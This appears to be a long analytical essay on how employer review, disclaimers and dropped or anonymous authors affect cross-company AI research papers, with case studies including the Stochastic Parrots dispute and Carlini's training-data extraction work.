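The day after the joint paper came out, Google published its own post, *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020). It doesn't discuss the law either. The two blog posts also differ on differential privacy, a way of training a model that limits the influence of any single record. In Google's post, Carlini calls it "one of the most principled techniques" and points readers to a module for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. The Berkeley post has a section titled "Differential Privacy Probably Won't Save the Day". Its authors suggest that training on the open web may be "a fundamentally flawed approach" and that companies should spend more on choosing data carefully. The joint paper takes a position between the two, presenting differential privacy as a strong guarantee that reduces accuracy, lengthens training and is hard to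 apply to web data. It advises developers to source their data carefully but doesn't question whether they should train on the web.

Individual words provide weaker evidence. Carlini, who complained in 2025 about legalistic hedging in scientific papers, described the same result more strongly when speaking alone. The December 2020 abstract introduces the finding about size neutrally: "For example, we find that larger models are more vulnerable than smaller models." For a talk at the University of Lübeck, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini (2021) began the equivalent sentence with "Most worryingly". He also listed "copyright code" among the extracted material, where the joint abstract says only "code". These differences are consistent with reviewers having toned down the abstract, but people also speak more freely in talks than in papers. The paper itself also uses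 "Worryingly" in its closing lessons, so reviewers did not ultimately keep the word out.

### How authors write for several reviewers

Authors who expect several reviews can choose sentences that all the reviewers are likely to accept. Readers can rarely tell from the published text whether they did this on purpose, and there are also good reasons for most of the habits below.

The easiest change is to soften the verbs. In the September 2026 paper, automation *could* trigger an intelligence explosion and policymakers *should consider* most of the remedies. Authors can also leave out numbers that they or their employers would disagree on. In the web summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, "some experts" think AI R&D could be fully automated within a few years, although one of the authors, Jack Clark, had published a probability and a date in his newsletter.

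Another habit is to address recommendations to no specific company. Carlini and colleagues hope that their work will prompt discussion among "other companies and research teams that train large LMs", and they list ways to reduce memorisation without asking Google, OpenAI or Apple to adopt any of them. The advice applies to every developer, so each can agree with it and assume that the others have more to do. This may be the most damaging adaptation for anyone who hopes a paper will change what companies do, because without a recommendation addressed to a particular company, nobody can later check whether that company followed it.

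Authors can also avoid naming companies, or name them only in connection with facts the companies have already published. Chan and colleagues, for example, cite Anthropic's published figure that its systems did 26% of its AI R&D with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Papers in this field can still name products. *Extracting Training Data* names GPT-2 throughout, and *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), a later paper on the same kind of attack, targets ChatGPT. The 2023 paper also speculates that companies keep the training data of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 secret to hide how they collect it and any private or licensed material it contains.

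Using only public data makes review easier, and for Carlini and colleagues it was also the ethical choice. They wanted to demonstrate an attack without exposing anybody's private messages, and GPT-2 was "nearly a perfect target" because OpenAI had released the model and had collected its training text from the public web. Using only public data also meant they had to present their work as a cautionary tale about sensitive data, although the companies that employed some of them may have had models on which they could have tested the risk directly.

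Finally, authors can list a disagreement without settling it. According to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio*, the September paper describes its evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, and goes through possible obstacles one by one, from limited computing power to long training times. A paragraph that gives both sides may be the most honest one the co-authors could write, and all of them can sign it even if some think limited computing power will stop an intelligence explosion and others think it won't.

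### Other reasons for cautious wording

That last example suggests that company review does not explain every cautious sentence. Co-authors who disagree will end up with cautious wording even if no employer reads the draft. Twenty-two academics writing about an uncertain future would also use "could" and "may" often, and rightly so, because the evidence does not support firmer claims.

Reviewers also correct mistakes, and several companies together know more than one. OpenAI's check against the training data made the 2020 results much more convincing than web searches alone could have. Removing the legal passage might also have been a correction. Carlini explains in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), written days after he announced he was leaving Google, that he and his co-authors were studying privacy, not copyright, and that he has no legal training. They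 had searched for data an attacker would want, like phone numbers, so their results reveal little about how often a model reproduces a novel. Lawyers on both sides of copyright cases have cited his papers anyway, sometimes wrongly. A reviewer who cut amateur legal analysis in 2020 could fairly claim to have prevented some of this.

This is a decent argument, but it explains only part of what happened. If Dave and Dastin's source is right, the authors had chosen to write about the law and dropped it only after the reviews. A reviewer worried about accuracy could have asked them to consult a law professor. And European privacy law is hardly a distraction in a paper about privacy. But that source is one unnamed person, and Carlini does not say in his essay whether he was sorry to lose the passage.

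The passage was cut even though all five authors who list only universities helped to write and edit the paper, according to its statement of contributions. University authors are supposed to be the safeguard, since no company can dismiss them. They could have refused to sign, but that would have wasted a year's work, including the students' work, over a few paragraphs. Three of them instead helped to write the Berkeley post. This was a sensible solution, and it probably works in general, because a company can veto the text its own staff sign but not what the other authors write afterwards. Unfortunately, people who cite the paper may never see the post.

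If authors abandon the papers that company review limits most, anyone who studies only published papers will think review is milder than it is. Suppose, in the model with four employers, that the university authors abandon any paper whose limit falls below 0.3. Only about 24% of papers then appear, and their average limit is 0.44, more than twice the model's average of 0.2 for all papers.

The most direct way to separate these causes would be to compare drafts before and after each company's review, with a note of who asked for each change. Corrections should weaken some claims and strengthen others, and should come with a reason that an outside expert would accept. Changes made to protect a company should nearly all weaken the text and cluster around its products, legal exposure and lobbying. Disagreement between authors should show up before any reviewer has seen the draft. By these tests,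 the removal of the legal passage looks like protection, since it weakened the text, concerned legal exposure and followed the review. The change from "worryingly" to "for example", if anyone made it, is too small to classify.

Companies are unlikely to hand over such drafts, so a researcher might have to count hedges in published papers. A useful comparison would hold the topic and number of authors fixed and vary the number of employers. Papers by academics from four universities would serve as a baseline, because they involve several institutions but no company review. If papers from four companies were no more cautious than this baseline, disagreement between coauthors would be the more likely explanation for the hedging. If caution rose with the number of companies, review would be the leading explanation, although authors censoring themselves in advance would produce the same pattern.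 A confidential survey could detect this self-censorship by asking each author which sentence they would have made stronger if writing alone, and why they didn't.

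## What disclaimers say and what they leave open

An author who dislikes a compromise sentence can still sign the paper if a footnote states that authors need not agree with all of it. An employer may tolerate the same sentence if the footnote also states that no company endorses the paper. Disclaimers therefore affect who signs, and what they sign, before publication. A disclaimer can deny four separate things, and few papers deny all four, even though the wording looks like one standard formula.

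### The four denials

Authors can say that they don't all accept every claim. This concerns only their disagreements with one another, so twenty academics with no ties to a company might print it too. They can say that their employers don't endorse the paper, which leaves open whether the authors themselves do. They can say that they wrote in a personal capacity, meaning that the paper was not part of their jobs. Finally, they can say that affiliations are listed only to identify people, as organisers of open letters often do with a line such as "affiliations for identification purposes only".

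Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. If a Google DeepMind researcher spent six months of paid time on a paper and agreed with all of it, but Google rejected its conclusions, only the denial of endorsement would be accurate. If another researcher wrote a paper over Christmas and the employer strongly approved of it, the only accurate claim would be that it was written outside the job.

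### The wordings compared

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) has a disclaimer on its first page. Its 24 authors include people who list OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as affiliations. They write that, because of the size of the group, "inclusion as an author does not entail endorsement of all ..." or "an endorsement on the part of any individual's organization". The bar for authorship was also fairly low, since the contributions they list include giving detailed feedback and taking part in a workshop on a draft.

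The careful wording "does not entail" means readers should not draw a conclusion from it, without denying that the conclusion is true. The sentence would still be accurate if all 24 authors accepted every claim and OpenAI's management strongly approved of the paper.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) repeats both denials in nearly the same words but exempts the corresponding author, Miles Brundage, from the denial of full agreement, so at least one of the 48 authors accepts every claim. The exemption doesn't seem to extend to AVERI, the organisation beside his name, because the denial of endorsement still covers "any individual's organization". The paper also gives a different reason, that its sections cover many empirical and normative topics. This is more informative than the size of the group because it suggests that authors vouch for the parts they know about. No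 author lists a frontier AI developer as an affiliation, so this is not a cross-lab paper, but Brundage was at OpenAI when he co-wrote the 2023 paper.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews research on AI risks, with guidance from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Yoshua Bengio chairs it and has "ultimate responsibility" for it, but according to the disclaimer it does not necessarily represent his views, those of anyone else in the writing or advisory groups, or those of the supporting governments. Bengio is therefore responsible for a text he may partly disagree with, whereas Brundage believes everything in his paper. The report lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as reviewers under their company names, not the names of individual staff. The disclaimer doesn't mention these companies, so readers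 have to rely on a separate assurance that the independent writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), a research agenda from a conference in May, includes contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They express views "in their individual capacities", which do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations. Yet the executive summary welcomes a high level of expert agreement "across global companies, countries, and institutions". The two statements are consistent if the experts happen to work at those companies, but a hurried reader will probably conclude that the companies agree. A companion report on AI agents also draws on "input from global frontier AI developers" about their safety practices, which is hard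 to give as an individual because the practices belong to the company.

Press accounts of the September 2026 paper describe two different disclaimers. According to Qubit's Hungarian article *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), the authors stress that the opinions are their own and not their workplaces'. Stan reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. The first disclaimer doesn't imply the second, because an employee can give a private opinion during working hours.

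*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for securing AI systems, has several authors from RAND, a US research institute. Its disclaimer of full agreement covers only the people thanked, not the authors, who instead disclose their interests. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems, and two of those three co-founded it and own shares. The disclosure lists the recommendations that could bring Irregular more business, such as standards for security testing and protocols for audits. RAND then gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them whether those interests had influenced the recommendations.

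A disclosure of interests helps readers decide how far to trust the authors, while a non-endorsement line mainly protects the employer. For example, Anderljung and colleagues discuss licensing AI developers, which could keep smaller competitors out of the market. Readers can see this possible conflict of interest from the affiliations, but a disclosure like RAND's would also cover shareholdings and identify the recommendations that might benefit each author's employer.

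| Document | Authors may reject some claims | Employers do not endorse it | Authors wrote outside their jobs | Affiliations only identify people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No such denial | No such denial |
| *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues | Yes, except Brundage | Yes | No such denial | No such denial |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues | Yes, including the chair | Only for governments | No such denial | No such denial |
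| *2026 Singapore Consensus*, Casper and colleagues | No such denial | Yes, "not necessarily" | Implied by "individual capacities" | No such denial |
| *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues | Only for people thanked | No such denial | No such denial | No such denial |
| September 2026 paper, as the press describes it | Not reported | Yes, in Qubit | Yes, in Stan | Not reported |

None of the first five documents states that affiliations are listed only for identification. Researchers normally list the place where they did the work, so they would have to say if they were doing something different. Listing several affiliations also makes it unclear which role someone contributed in. Gillian Hadfield, for example, lists the University of Toronto, two research institutes and OpenAI on the 2023 paper. Missing affiliations weaken disclaimers about employers' views. Dawn Song lists only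 Berkeley on the September paper, so readers have no reason to connect its disclaimer with Meta.

### Facts that weaken a claim of personal capacity

Authors decide for themselves whether to claim a personal capacity, and readers have to judge the claim from other facts.

The most obvious question that disclaimers leave open is who paid for the author's time. Yonadav Shavit lists only Harvard on the 2023 paper, but a footnote explains that he did the work "while an independent contractor for OpenAI". Without the footnote, readers would have taken him for an academic. Anderljung and colleagues sensibly don't claim to have written in a personal capacity. They use asterisks to credit three people with a significant contribution that included writing, and two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, list OpenAI as an affiliation. Researchers rarely keep fixed hours, so it may be more useful to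 ask whether the employer would count the paper towards the author's work for the year.

The use of company data or models is another sign of company involvement. An employee who runs an experiment on an unreleased model needs the employer's computers and almost certainly its permission, so the resulting paper is not a spare-time project, even if the opinions in it are entirely the employee's own. This is less of a concern for the September paper, because its company figures come from published documents.

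The use of paid time or company data counts against the claim that authors wrote outside their jobs, but it doesn't show that their employer agrees with the paper. Universities pay people to write things on which the university takes no position, and a company could do the same.

Prior approval could count as evidence of endorsement, depending on what the company checked. Former CIA officers who publish a book normally print a statement that the agency reviewed it to prevent the disclosure of classified information, and that this does not mean the agency endorses their views. A company that removes only trade secrets is in a similar position. If a company's managers ask for a more positive tone, as Google's did in 2020, the company has helped choose the words and can't as easily disown them.

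Promotion is stronger evidence of a company's support, because a company does not have to publicise its employees' private opinions. If it announces a paper on its own website and offers the authors for interviews, readers can fairly assume that it likes the message. The September paper came out through a university programme, so its release does not give that impression.

An author's seniority makes it harder to believe that they speak only for themselves. Readers can easily believe this of a junior researcher at OpenAI, since she may have no influence over what the company does. Jakub Pachocki is its chief scientist, and Qubit notes that OpenAI wants to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. His opinion about automating AI research presumably affects how OpenAI goes about it. This doesn't make the paper OpenAI's policy, because other executives and the board may disagree with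 him. But it would be odd for OpenAI to treat its chief scientist's view of its main research goal as a private matter.

### How governments handle the same problem

Governments also publish documents that they don't want people to mistake for policy. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of 2023, "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government). It also doesn't represent the views of its expert reviewers, who "only provided comments for consideration". The government published the paper on its own website as official work, not as anyone's personal work, and denied only that it was policy.

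The paper disclaims government positions, but its introduction states one, though a very mild one: "the UK government believes more research into AI risk is needed". Readers have to assume that the disclaimer covers everything except that sentence.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* repeats "This is not a statement of government policy" from page to page, so anyone who copies a single page also copies the disclaimer. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote the foreword. Her seniority is somewhat similar to Pachocki's, but the disclaimer is easier to believe in her case because she advises the ministers who decide policy. Outsiders can't see such a clear division between advice and decisions at an AI company.

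The US ethics rules for federal employees are useful because they test whether outside writing relates to the author's official duties. Under section 2635.807 of the standards of conduct, employees generally can't accept outside pay for writing that does. The tests include whether the invitation came mainly because of the person's position rather than expertise, whether the text draws substantially on nonpublic official information, and whether much of it concerns the employee's own work over the past year or a current agency policy. Employees may mention their official title as one of several biographical details. They may also use it with an article in a scientific or professional journal if a reasonably prominent disclaimer states that the views are not necessarily the agency's.

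By these tests, the September paper would relate to Pachocki's duties even though it uses no secrets. A federal official in the same position could still write it and call the opinions personal, but generally couldn't take a fee for it. The rules don't apply to OpenAI, but they show that whose opinion a paper expresses is a separate question from whether it relates to the author's job. The phrase "personal capacity" doesn't distinguish between them, and the September paper could express Pachocki's own opinions and still relate to his job.

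### What readers lose when nobody has to agree

When a paper has many authors, a statement that they don't all agree with every claim is usually honest. Suppose each of 24 authors has a probability of 0.95 of accepting any given claim, independently of the others. The probability that all 24 accept it is then 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29. With 48 authors, it falls to about 0.09. Real co-authors choose one another partly because they agree, so unanimity is presumably more common than this, but some disagreement is still very likely.

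The same footnote would also be true of a paper whose main recommendation half the authors rejected, so readers can't tell from it whether the authors agreed. They also can't tell from the author list whether Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, accepted a particular sentence in it.

A paper can contain a recommendation that most of its authors reject, even though a majority accepts each step of the argument for it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose three authors are deciding whether to recommend that governments regulate AI developers. Ann believes that dangerous abilities can appear without warning and that companies won't police themselves, so she wants regulation. Bob agrees about the abilities but trusts the companies. Carla distrusts the companies but expects plenty of warning. Two of the three accept each premise, but only Ann accepts the conclusion.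 If they vote on the text sentence by sentence, they may print the conclusion because it seems to follow from the premises they approved, and the disclaimer allows Bob and Carla to sign. There is no evidence that this happened in any of the papers here, but their disclaimers would permit it.

The footnote also makes it easy for authors to revise their position later. All of them can take credit for a recommendation that becomes popular, but if it embarrasses an author's employer, that author can say it was among the claims they never accepted, and nobody outside the group can show otherwise.

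Still, requiring every author to accept every claim would probably make cross-lab papers weaker, because the strictest employer would set the limit for every sentence. An employer that can point to a disclaimer may approve a sentence it would otherwise block. Readers get a stronger text but know less about who believes it. This is good for readers who want to assess the arguments themselves but bad for those who treat the list of names as evidence that experts agree.

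### Ways to show who holds which claim

The easiest remedy is the exemption that Brundage and colleagues use. If one named person accepts the whole paper, readers know that somebody believes it and whom to ask about it. In a cross-lab paper, this person would probably have to be an academic, because a company employee who vouched for every sentence would attract the most attention from their employer. Readers would therefore still not know what the company authors believe.

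Listing authors by section would reveal more. Gekker and colleagues had subject experts write the individual sections, while the lead authors edited the whole. A paper organised this way could print names under each section and state that authors answer only for their own. This might also reduce the effect of several company reviews. In the earlier model with four employers, a section whose authors all work for one of them would have an average limit of 0.5 instead of 0.2. The reduction depends on the other three companies not objecting to their employees' names on the same cover. Named sections would also make it easier for a company to identify which employee wrote a passage it dislikes.

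Authors could also record their dissents, as US Supreme Court justices routinely do when they join an opinion except for a numbered part. A co-author could sign "except section 4". But if an OpenAI employee dissented from a limit on capabilities growth, many people would read it as OpenAI's objection, so the employee might prefer a vague disclaimer. To avoid this, the authors could vote anonymously on each main recommendation and print the result, such as "19 of 22 agree". Readers still wouldn't know which three didn't agree, but they could distinguish near-unanimity from a narrow majority.

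Contribution statements are already common and can tell readers things a disclaimer doesn't. The asterisks in the 2023 paper, for example, show that OpenAI staff were among its main writers. But these statements don't record whether contributors agree with the result. CRediT, a standard list of 14 contributor roles that many journals use, includes writing, funding and supervision, but has no role for agreement. A paper could record each contributor's agreement in one extra column.

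These remedies help only if the information stays with the claims when others repeat them. GovAI's more strongly worded web summary of the September paper by Chan and colleagues has no disclaimer. One sentence beneath the names, like the one the Government Office for Science repeats, would have been enough.

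## When authors drop out, lose their byline or leave the company

A disclaimer covers only the people named on the paper. Some contributors are never listed, and others are named on the first draft but not the last. Readers who want to know what experts at rival companies think see only the views of those still listed, and usually can't tell how many contributors are missing or why.

### Ways off the author list

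The simplest way for a paper to lose an author is for her employer to refuse to let her sign it after she has helped write it. Her co-authors must then either change the text or continue without her. Continuing without her may let them write something stronger, because her employer's limit no longer applies, but she won't be there to raise any doubts she had about the argument.

Employees can also lose their byline because approval comes too late. Many AI conferences don't let authors add names after the deadline, so if a company takes six weeks to review a paper due in four, its employee is left off, even though the company never refused and may not have meant to exclude them. This is a particular risk for cross-lab papers, because co-authors whose companies approved the paper quickly won't want to wait for the next conference.

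An author who objects to the edits that reviewers demand may withdraw, or may complain and sign anyway, so a name on a paper doesn't prove that the author was happy with the text. Nicholas Carlini seems to have complained and signed. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that Carlini sent a long internal email about changes that Google's lawyers had made to a paper on language models, and compared the changes to "Big Brother stepping in". According to the email, the lawyers had played down the problems and removed references to Google's own technology. This was presumably the December 2020 paper on extracting training data, which lists Carlini first.

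Authors also change jobs. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, his team was working on a way to describe levels of AI capability, and he hoped he could still publish a paper about it with the company. When an author changes employers, the old one may control the data and drafts, and the new one may have its own review process. A researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI halfway through a project can also turn an ordinary company paper into an unplanned cross-lab one.

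Finally, a contributor may get thanks instead of authorship. Each group sets its own bar for authorship, and many would give only thanks for the kind of feedback that counted towards authorship of *Frontier AI Regulation*. An employee whose company objects to her being named as an author may settle for the acknowledgements, or ask her co-authors to leave her out. Something like this may explain why, as Dave and Dastin found, Google's researchers got no credit in the paper on recommendation systems.

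### What authorship rules require

The best-known authorship rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which sets four conditions. An author must have contributed substantially to the idea, design, data or analysis; drafted the text or revised it critically; approved the final version; and agreed to be accountable for the whole work. People who meet only some of these conditions belong in the acknowledgements. Journals in other fields have adopted the rules, but AI conferences generally leave the decision to the authors.

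An employer's refusal affects the last two conditions. If a researcher at OpenAI designs a study and writes half the paper, but OpenAI forbids her to approve the final version, then on a literal reading she is not an author. The committee anticipated part of this problem and warns against disqualifying people who did the work by denying them the chance to revise or approve the text. But the warning is meant for colleagues and supervisors, and a company's lawyers have no duty to follow it.

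The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, says an editor who is asked to remove an author's name should ask for the reason and get the agreement of all the authors, including the one being removed. This guidance is useful when a professor tries to remove a student's name, but it helps readers much less when the pressure comes from an employer, because an employee who wants to keep her job will probably agree.

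AI researchers usually post their papers first on arXiv, a free online repository. Earlier versions normally remain available there even if the authors withdraw the paper, so anyone can notice a name that vanished between the first version and the second. A company that wants to keep an employee's name off a paper without attracting attention therefore has to act before the first posting, because changes to a private draft don't appear in the public record.

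Editors call someone a ghost author if they did an author's work but readers have no way to know. The classic cases come from medicine, where a drug company's writers draft an article and a professor signs it, so that the company's message looks independent. An AI company that removes its staff from a critical paper has the opposite motive, to avoid association with a message it dislikes. Both practices mislead readers. In the AI case, they might dismiss a warning as academic speculation without knowing that people who build the systems helped write it. However, somebody who sent two pages of comments is not a ghost author, and a paper that explains who is missing conceals much less.

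### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The dispute at Google that led to Timnit Gebru's departure also concerned a paper's author list. According to Simonite, Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, in September 2020 whether she had written about the ethics of large language models. Bender hadn't, and they decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Margaret Mitchell and three others from their team, which made seven authors, five of them at Google.

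The title of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* compares a language model to a parrot that repeats phrases at random without understanding them. The paper surveys earlier research without new experiments, and Mitchell expected people to find it boring. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research, knew about the draft by October and told Gebru that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

In late November, after the authors had submitted the paper to a conference, an executive named Megan Kacholia gave Gebru a week to retract it or remove her own name and those of several members of her team. On Thanksgiving her manager, Samy Bengio, read her the confidential list of objections. According to her account and notes, the objections were that the authors treated some topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid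 the problems. The list contained no specific edits, and she wrote a six-page reply asking how to revise the paper.

On Monday 30 November Kacholia asked for confirmation that the authors would either withdraw the paper or take Google's affiliations off it. The next day Gebru offered to remove herself as an author if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and made the process more transparent in future. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had made arrangements for her team. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". On Wednesday Kacholia rejected the offer and wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", partly because of her message to the mailing list.

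Gebru says that Google fired her. Google says that it accepted and expedited her resignation, Dave and Dastin report. Both sides can point to Tuesday's email, in which Gebru said that she would leave under certain conditions but did not set a date. Google then chose the next day. Most people would call that a dismissal, although its legal status might be less clear.

Dean's stated reason was that the paper ignored relevant research, though his complaint about energy use concerned only one of its eight sections. Google later told Simonite that managers had been guarded about their feedback because they feared Gebru would spread it around the company. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, but a company may hold its staff to a higher standard than a conference does, so the acceptance doesn't prove Dean wrong.

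The ultimatum is harder to reconcile with Dean's explanation. Removing the Google employees' names would have distanced Google from the paper without adding any of the missing citations. Google could reasonably reply that no employer wants its name on work it considers weak. But dropping the affiliation would have been enough for that, and Kacholia first demanded that the employees' own names be removed. A Google employee with experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with other Google teams working on responsible AI. Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper, or exactly why.

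The paper appeared in March 2021 with four names: Bender, Gebru, the graduate student Angelina McMillan-Major, and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". The fourth is Margaret Mitchell, and the affiliation recalls the title of Gebru's six-page reply, "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". In the acknowledgements, the authors explain that seven people wrote the paper and that some had to remove their names because their employer required it, but they don't say who.

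Mitchell was presumably still at Google when the authors prepared the final version. Google fired her on 19 February, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and taken confidential documents from the company. Her lawyers said that Google had dismissed her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Neither side cited the altered byline as the reason. Mitchell had earlier told executives that publishing the paper would support Google's case that it could police itself.

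The attempt to keep Google's name away from the paper failed. Bender didn't work for Google, and she gave the draft to a journalist. By 4 December, according to MIT Technology Review (2020), more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a protest letter. The conference dropped Google as a sponsor. The following April, some founding editors of a new journal on AI ethics called for industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work, a question Gebru had repeatedly asked about the paper.

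### Researchers who left over limits on publishing

El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi put his academic affiliation on a paper instead of Google's while he worked there. He told Bloomberg that Google had raised questions about his taking part in the research under its affiliation, and that he used his academic credentials to avoid the process of defending the work. He left in February 2023 because, he said, Google refused to engage directly with ethical problems. Insurance Journal reprinted the Bloomberg story as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority, but the story includes no reply about his paper.

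Google may have been uncomfortable because *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that no one can make a large model both highly accurate and secure. The most accurate models memorise enormous amounts of training data, much of it from users who differ widely from one another, and some of these users are fake. Statisticians have proved limits on how accurately anyone can estimate even a simple average from such data while protecting every user's privacy or resisting false records. The paper argues that training a model is very unlikely to be easier than estimating an average, so a secure model has to be less accurate. Bloomberg's story describes this as a mathematical impossibility, but the paper's claim is a little weaker, because the step from averages to language models is argued rather than proved.

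The current text lists El-Mhamdi under École Polytechnique and the company Calicarpa. It mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released the month after he left Google, and ends with a call for a moratorium on rushed deployment. Bjarnason (2023), a web developer, writes in a note about the paper that Google had "apparently" forced the writers to tone down the first version and that they revised it after leaving. He gives no source. Comparing the two versions on arXiv could show what the writers changed, but they might have added the stronger passages because of GPT-4 rather than because they had left Google.

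In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, published in October 2024, Miles Brundage says he helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and considers some limits reasonable, but "for me the constraints have become too much". OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He doesn't claim that OpenAI refused any particular paper. His complaint is mainly about time and friction, which fits the late-approval route better than outright refusal.

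Brundage also says he left because he wanted to be less biased and had already told OpenAI's leaders most of what he had to say. He couldn't decide which reason mattered most. Press reports simplified his account, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* gave the publishing constraints as his only reason. OpenAI did not respond when Business Insider asked about his departure. Less than two years after leaving, Brundage vouched for every claim in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which would have been difficult for an OpenAI employee.

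OpenAI's economic research team was part of Brundage's group until he left, then moved under a new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. A year later the team was the subject of the *Wired* report about OpenAI's reluctance to publish bad news on jobs. Tom Cunningham, one of the staff who left, now works at METR. Gizmodo, relaying *Wired*, says he wrote in an internal message that the team was in effect working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. Chatterji reportedly answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whose job includes defending the company's reputation.

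OpenAI denies that it became more reluctant. It says it has only expanded the team's scope, according to the extract of *Wired*'s story in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. A company statement in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* lists societal disruptions as well as benefits among the team's subjects. In 2026 OpenAI also invited outside economists to propose studies for it to support. This counts somewhat in its favour, because it can't easily stop a university economist from publishing a gloomy result. But it chooses which proposals to support, and one of its criteria is fit with the programme's priorities.

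These accounts come from people who left, and researchers who are content with publication review have no reason to announce it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, as Hindustan Times recounts. But some researchers can express alarming views without resigning. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger wrote this on social media, not in a paper, but it shows that employers differ in what they tolerate.

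### How dropouts change the apparent agreement

Suppose 12 people work on a paper and 8 of them (67%) accept its main claim. Then one supporter changes jobs and leaves the paper, and three of the four objectors decide not to sign. That leaves 8 authors, 7 of whom accept the claim, so support appears to have risen to 88% even though nobody has changed their mind or done anything dishonest.

The size of the effect depends on how much likelier one side is to stay. Seven in eight of those who accept the claim stayed, but only one in four of the objectors did, so acceptance made staying 3.5 times as likely. The original odds were 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, and multiplying them by 3.5 gives 7 to 1:

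(8/4) × (7/8)/(1/4) = 7

If both sides had dropped out at the same rate, the odds would have stayed the same, however many people left.

Company review can have the opposite effect. Suppose the claim embarrasses one employer, which forbids three of the eight supporters to sign, while all the objectors stay. Then 5 of the 9 remaining authors accept the claim, or 56%, and the paper looks more divided than the original group was. Both effects seem plausible in a paper that asks governments to regulate AI companies, since researchers who think the request is wrong may choose to leave, and employers may forbid some who think it is right to sign.

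A paper could state how many contributors dropped out without naming them, and readers could use that number to estimate how many of the original group accepted a claim. If 7 of 8 authors accept the claim and 4 other contributors have left, then between 7 and 11 of the original 12 accepted it, or between 58% and 92%.

People who write cross-lab papers rarely record who dropped out. No public account of the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues mentions anybody who worked on it and didn't sign, but that doesn't show whether anyone left. "Stochastic Parrots" is well documented only because the argument over it became public. A researcher who withdraws from a joint paper after a polite conversation with a manager has good reason to keep quiet about it, and so do co-authors who hope to work with that company again.

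### Withheld names and anonymous signatures

In a survey for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to judge 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do. Of the 51 who responded, 33 later allowed the paper to print their names and 18 (35%) did not.

Staff of AI developers seem to have been more cautious about being named than other respondents. Twenty-five respondents said they worked at such a company, but only 12 people on the public list give one as their affiliation, 11 at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. Nobody lists OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. If those 12 are the only company staff on the list, 13 of the 25 withheld their names, compared with 5 of the other 26 respondents. The gap may be smaller, because people chose how to describe themselves. Gillian Hadfield, for example, is listed only under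 the University of Toronto and one of its institutes, although she also listed OpenAI on *Frontier AI Regulation* that year.

Schuett and colleagues collected names and answers on separate forms and included all 51 responses in their results. Unlike in a paper, the 18 people who withheld their names still had their views counted. On a scale from −2 to 2, company staff agreed with the statements more strongly on average (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people from civil society (1.36). If the survey had discarded those 18 responses, and the people who gave them were typical of their sectors, the overall average would have fallen only from about 1.40 to 1.36. The bias would have been small because respondents largely agreed. It could be large on a question that divided company staff from everyone else.

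The best-known anonymous signatures by AI company staff are on *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees of AI developers signed it, six of them anonymously. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two of the seven who had left. The only named signatory who still worked at an AI developer was at Google DeepMind.

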